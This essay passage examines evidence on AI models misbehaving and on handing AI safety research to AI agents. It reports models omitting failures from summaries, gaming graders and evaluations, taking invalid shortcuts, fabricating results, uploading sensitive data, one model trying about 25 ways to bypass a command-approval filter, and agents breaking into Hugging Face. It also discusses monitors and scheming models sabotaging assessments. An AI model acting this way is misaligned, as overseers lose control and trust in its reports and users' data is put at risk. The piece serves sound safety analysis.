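It is hard to tell whether later models do better, because the published tests change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 list no impossible-task test in their contents. The Opus 4.8 card does include a related test, in which the model is given a record of flawed coding work, presented as its own, and a user asks for a summary without mentioning any problems. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic cautions that the records were shorter than many real ones and that the model had not produced them itself.

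According to the same card, Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated early in training about a grader that nobody had mentioned. While adding a post to a shop's scheduling tool, it listed what the grader would probably check. Anthropic saw no clear cases of this in the final model, but says the early ones imply that the model was putting the appearance of success ahead of actual success. In another transcript, a version without the usual safeguards thought it could not fully meet two requirements together, so it favoured the one that a grader could check more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that a worker who gets a bonus for only one part of a job will likewise favour that part.

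### How often it happens in ordinary work

OpenAI also examined real coding tasks from its own employees. In about 1 in 400 of them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. At a rate of 1 in 400, 1,000 employees who each gave it ten tasks a day would encounter about 25 such actions daily. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

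Anthropic monitored the use of Opus 5 inside the company and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's, because the two companies counted different kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's rate is also per completion, which is a single response, and a coding task can take hundreds of them. At 100 responses per task, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 1% of tasks.

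Anthropic says Opus 5 was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and had no goal of its own. The blogger Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes Anthropic's account of an extreme case involving Mythos Preview. A user asked the model to move some code while the safety filter that approves routine commands was down. Over about 70 exchanges, the model tried roughly 25 ways of running commands without approval. The last would have saved a workaround in the user's personal settings, where it could have outlasted the session.

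In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

Reports like these are strong evidence that a behaviour occurs outside artificial tests, but weaker evidence of how common it is. They include only what monitors noticed, and monitors often rely on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that seeing a patient's own diagnosis made GPT-5.5 more likely to give the same diagnosis, even though its reasoning could discuss the patient's view warily and appear not to use it. If a model's drug review relied on the manufacturer's summary in the same way, the official could read all of the model's reasoning without finding out.

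*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that the AI judges in that card were mostly from the same family as the model they assessed. The judges' agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions, much as Rao and Callison-Burch's judges repeated each other's errors.

Developers also decide which results to publish. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. This is good evidence that such tests can stop a commercial product, but press reports without scores do not show how bad the model was. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders would need to know how the company had changed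 the model before they could judge whether it behaves better in general or mainly on the tests its predecessor failed.

Logs that researchers can read in full avoid some of these problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs from public collections. In 72% of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. The paper also discusses an example from elsewhere, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An independent judge who read the logs could probably have caught many of these errors. However, a Claude model did all the annotation, and the runs came from test questions, not customers'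 work.

### Right answers reached by invalid shortcuts

A model can also give a correct answer without doing the reasoning the question was meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues audited solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call it *solution hacking* when the final answer is right but the model has replaced an essential step with a shortcut that does not establish the answer. In chemistry, for example, a model may recall a likely compound and check that it fits some of the data without ruling out other compounds. Trying out candidates is legitimate if the problem allows it and the search covers every possibility.

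| Problems | Shortcuts, all models | Shortcuts, strongest current models |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions | 37.4% | 26.3% |

GPT-4.1, a much older model, relied on shortcuts in 44.1% of its answers that an ordinary test would mark as correct. The share was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and lowest, at 8.2%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In a separate comparison of successive Opus versions, the rate of shortcuts fell to 20.4% with Opus 4.7 and rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also did very well at summarising flawed code, so a good result on one test of honesty is weak evidence of how a model behaves on other work.

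A panel of AI models decided which solutions were hacked. When Ren and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of experts on about 300 solutions, it had missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. They conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but this holds only where shortcuts are common. With those error rates, the panel would count too few if more than about 30% of solutions used shortcuts, and too many otherwise. If the true rate were 10%, it would report

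0.61 × 10% + 0.17 × 90% ≈ 21%.

Shortcuts probably do become more common as tasks get harder, since the experts found them in 35% of the hard solutions they examined and the panel flagged very few of the easy ones. The figures for individual models are less certain.

The definition of a hack is also debatable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so multiplying the six primes proves that the answer is right, which is enough for someone who only wanted the primes.

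In another experiment, Ren and colleagues told models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. With the strictest version of this instruction, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Of the 8.2 points lost, 4.8 came from a drop in answers that relied on shortcuts, but the other 3.4 came from a drop in properly derived ones.

The method matters most when nobody can check the answer. For a familiar drug, a model could recall that doctors consider it safe for the liver, then look for studies that agree. The conclusion would be right, and a checker that compared it with the known answer would reward it, as happens with reward hacking in training. The same method would fail on a new drug because there would be no reputation to recall, and that is when the official most needs a review.

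### When producing work is easier than checking it

As models produce more, the people who check their work can fall behind. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. The answers are self-reported, and Google, which sells AI models, helped run the survey. A growing backlog could also mean that good ideas are arriving faster, although scientists would still have to test them to find out which are good.

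STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, up from about 800 in previous years, even though new rules limit each author to five papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

The rules also make submissions public under the authors' names and require a video in which an author explains the work. In terms of the economic models, the authors are now agents whose effort the committee cannot see, and a written proof has become a poor signal of that effort. A video is harder to produce without understanding the paper, but it does not show that the theorem is true. The committee still has to find reviewers for twice as many papers. Both authors and reviewers may use AI, so some of the reviews will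 also need to be checked.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check a proof without anyone reading all of it. A person or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language, where each step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule, and a proof checker such as Lean tests every step. Readers have to trust the checker, which is far easier to inspect than a long proof, but they don't have to trust the model. Persuasive writing doesn't help a proof pass, because the checker tests only whether the rules allow each step.

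On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof by AI that quantum Yang–Mills theory without matter is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

Five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. The computer had already verified that the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but no program can verify that the theorem matches the question mathematicians and physicists wanted answered. Physicists have long known how to construct a quantum field theory in four dimensions whose particles never interact. If the formal statement had required only some quantum field theory, that example would have satisfied it, just as an empty list passes a sorting test that checks only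 whether the output is in order. Someone with expertise had to compare the definitions with the original problem, which required much less reading than going through the whole proof.

The experts also had to judge where the ideas came from, which a proof checker does not test. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues say that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on.

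Formal checking therefore spares people from having to follow a long argument, but they must still specify what it should prove. This is worthwhile in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on a definition. The official with the drug review could have a computer check the statistics in the same way, but nobody has formally defined when a registry has lost too many patients for its results to be trusted.

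## Delegating AI safety research to AI

Nobody has a formal definition of a safe AI model, and testing a powerful model's safety directly would be dangerous. Much safety research is therefore hard to specify and hard to check. AI companies have nevertheless started giving some of it to AI models, so part of a model's work is to provide evidence about whether the company can trust the next model.

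### Each generation helps to align the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe a version of the plan that draws on proposals by Carlsmith, Clymer and Leike. A company starts with a model that can write code and run experiments, and confirms that it is not scheming. Copies of this model then work with human researchers on how to align its successor. They produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company uses the successor for work that includes assessing the next model. People delegate more at each step, and hand over the main responsibility once models are better than humans at all the relevant research.

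Supporters' main argument is speed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more promising ideas than people to try them, and that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours. Agents also cost less than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. If AI speeds up the rest of AI development, safety research done only by people could fall behind. And if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, no model has to assess one far more capable than itself.

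However, small steps mean many handovers. If each handover had a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten independent handovers would be about 18%. After a single mistake, the scheming model could sabotage the later assessments.

### How much research AI already leads

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It based the estimate on ratings by its own models. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out that a person can do this without understanding the work.

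Google DeepMind said in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to the news site Decrypt. FutureSearch (2026) notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since said that AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

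METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before November 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly to AI helping researchers rather than working alone. None of these figures is specific to safety research, and progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence of progress on work that depends on judgement.

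### Nine agents and one score

In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave AI agents a safety problem with a clear score. The problem was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and the score was the share of the performance gap recovered. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters taught one with 4 billion to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap.

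Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in separate workspaces, sharing findings and code. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, their best method recovered 97% of the gap, at a total cost of about $18,000. One of their simple methods recovered 68% by training the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them.

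The comparison with people is not quite even, because the agents could invent methods while the two researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also score their methods as often as they liked, which let them keep whatever happened to do well on that test set. Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, and the code result was still double the human baseline. Another leading method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

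The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical write-up, it had recovered only 78% of the gap. The result is therefore little evidence about the best method, which had recovered 97%. Wen and colleagues suspect they did a poor job of drawing out the larger model's own preferences, which the method needs to correct the teacher's labels.

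The agents also gamed the evaluation. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, some kept rerunning a method until it got a lucky score, and some worked out hidden answers from changes in their scores. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and fixing one led to others. Testing on less familiar data did not always expose these tricks, because that data shared some patterns with the mathematics and coding data. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

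Anthropic says it chose a problem for the experiment that was "unusually well-suited to automation", and that most alignment problems are much less neat. It says people must inspect both the results and the methods. It expects the bottleneck to move from having ideas to evaluating them, and warns that agents may eventually produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.

### From one problem to ten

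Chen and colleagues' follow-up in August extended the approach to ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small open model and tried to raise its scores on several public benchmarks. The best methods also raised scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

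Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven problems the researchers worked on, the AI agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Their last experiment comes closest to the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is much better than April's result on a production model. However, the score came from Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour,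 and Sonnet 5 had also used Petri scores to choose its training data. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts on small models (2.4%), and none of the methods from those 39 attempts was among the final results. The monitor was also a Claude model, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

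They argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because researchers can use a benchmark to measure whether a method works, instead of relying on a person's fallible judgment. This answers part of the objection from Bowkis and colleagues, but only for failures that people already know how to measure. A new kind of failure has no benchmark, and testing for a failure that appears only after days of work would take far longer than the 30-minute training runs in this study.

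### How honest agents could mislead

A company with all these results still has to decide what they imply about a model it has not yet released. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this step could go badly wrong even if no agent is scheming. The agents could produce research that looks convincing but is mistaken, and the company could wrongly conclude from it that the model is safe.

Errors in research done by AI agents are likely to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training agents on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could recognize the test from the file name. Agents can produce more papers than anyone has time to read closely, and some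 of their arguments may be too difficult for any human reviewer to assess. If agents also design the measures on which later studies try to improve scores, a flaw in one measure affects every study that uses it.

Human scientists make lasting mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. The delay did little harm, but in safety research, people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

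Bowkis and colleagues support this argument with examples of current models' errors, but they don't measure how often safety assessments would be wrong. Anthropic's April experiment partly supports the argument, because the agents used tricks that the test's designers hadn't expected. But the designers found the tricks, so the experiment also shows a case where human review worked.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

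An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each paper has a probability of 0.8 of being favourable if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is not. All ten are favourable. If the papers are independent, this has a probability of 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 for a safe model and 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 for an unsafe one, so the remaining risk is

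0.0001 / (0.107 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten papers is false, and that every paper would then be favourable whether or not the model is safe. The two probabilities become

0.9 × 0.107 + 0.1 ≈ 0.197 and 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 ≈ 0.100,

and the risk is 0.100 / (0.197 + 0.100), or about 34%. A company that treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

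More papers of the same kind would not help.

| Papers, all favourable | Risk if independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 36% |
| 4 | 6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 48% |

After the fourth paper, the risk rises again, because even a safe model should produce an unfavourable paper now and then. A long run of favourable papers suggests that the assumption has failed and that the papers provide no evidence about the model. Eight favourable papers and two unfavourable ones would be more reassuring than ten favourable ones. If the assumption had failed, all ten would be favourable, so the two unfavourable papers would show that it holds, and the risk would be about 3%.

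Papers that rely on different assumptions reduce risk more than extra papers that rely on the same one. If five of the ten papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of failing, the risk remaining after ten favourable papers would be about 7%.

Copies of one model may not provide much variety. Human researchers also share training and fashions, but copies of a model share all their parameters as well. In the April experiment, agents that did not get different starting points soon settled on similar ideas. In the August experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach.

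In practice, nobody would know that the chance of a failed assumption is 10%, or have a complete list of the assumptions. To bring the risk in this example below 1%, a company would have to be sure that the chance is below about one in 1,000.

### Why transfer and decomposition may not be enough

One response is to train agents on tasks with known answers and rely on the skill to carry over. For instance, a company could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then be good at designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues object that the agent learns only about the existing tests, which may not measure honesty well. And if the company can't judge the new experiment, it can't tell whether the skill has carried over.

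Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to evaluate research that has no clear score. But without a clear score, it is hard to tell whether a method works. One of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but made results worse on code, and the researchers knew this only because they had the answers for both.

The other response is to split an assessment into parts that people can judge, as in debate. Bowkis and colleagues think some of the parts would still be hard to judge. For example, a judge might have to decide how much people can learn about the next model from an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and experts could easily disagree. They accept that splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

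They also object that existing protocols don't work well for recombining parts that are uncertain and depend on each other. In the example, a judge could check all ten papers, get every probability right, and still report a risk of 0.1%. A critic could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely it is to be false, which is another judgement without an answer key.

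Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on how well they combine predictions about related events. They also suggest having one team use agents to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. To give people less to read, a company could have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. The agent would score well if a second agent could predict the conclusions of the original papers from the new studies alone. But if the original papers shared a false assumption, an accurate condensed version would share it too.

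### Checking that people understand the research

As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. However, Li and colleagues report the use of models to criticise proofs in mathematical training, which arguably counts as a simple protocol of this kind. For most research, the safeguard is still a person who approves the work.

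That person may not understand it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work driven by models. Bodkin and colleagues also examined code reviews in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code that showed signs of AI use and by 54% for other code. Over about the same period, the typical regular contributor's output grew 2.8-fold. If the amount of code grew that much and reviewers wrote the same number of comments, the rate would fall by about 64%. So reviewers may be working as hard as before but have much more code to read.

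Their remedy is a *comprehension audit*. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it for perhaps ninety minutes. Staff may not use AI to answer. For every important aspect of the design, the code and the process, at least one of them must be able to explain what the team did and why. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can fully do that. If the team fails, the company must pause the work and any release that depends on it until the team can show that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, its permission to release anything is suspended.

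Auditors would not need to examine everything. If the staff responsible for a share f of projects lacked the necessary understanding, n random audits would find at least one such project with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

When f is 25%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance. When f is 5%, it takes 90.

No company has tried the idea, and the people who proposed it say the grading standards are still immature. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to give its staff failing grades, and competition could push companies to weaken the audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

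An audit of this kind could reveal that nobody had read the ten papers closely, or that nobody could say what they assumed. It would be less likely to reveal that the assumption was false, because people can understand an assumption well and still be wrong to believe it, as many nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether.
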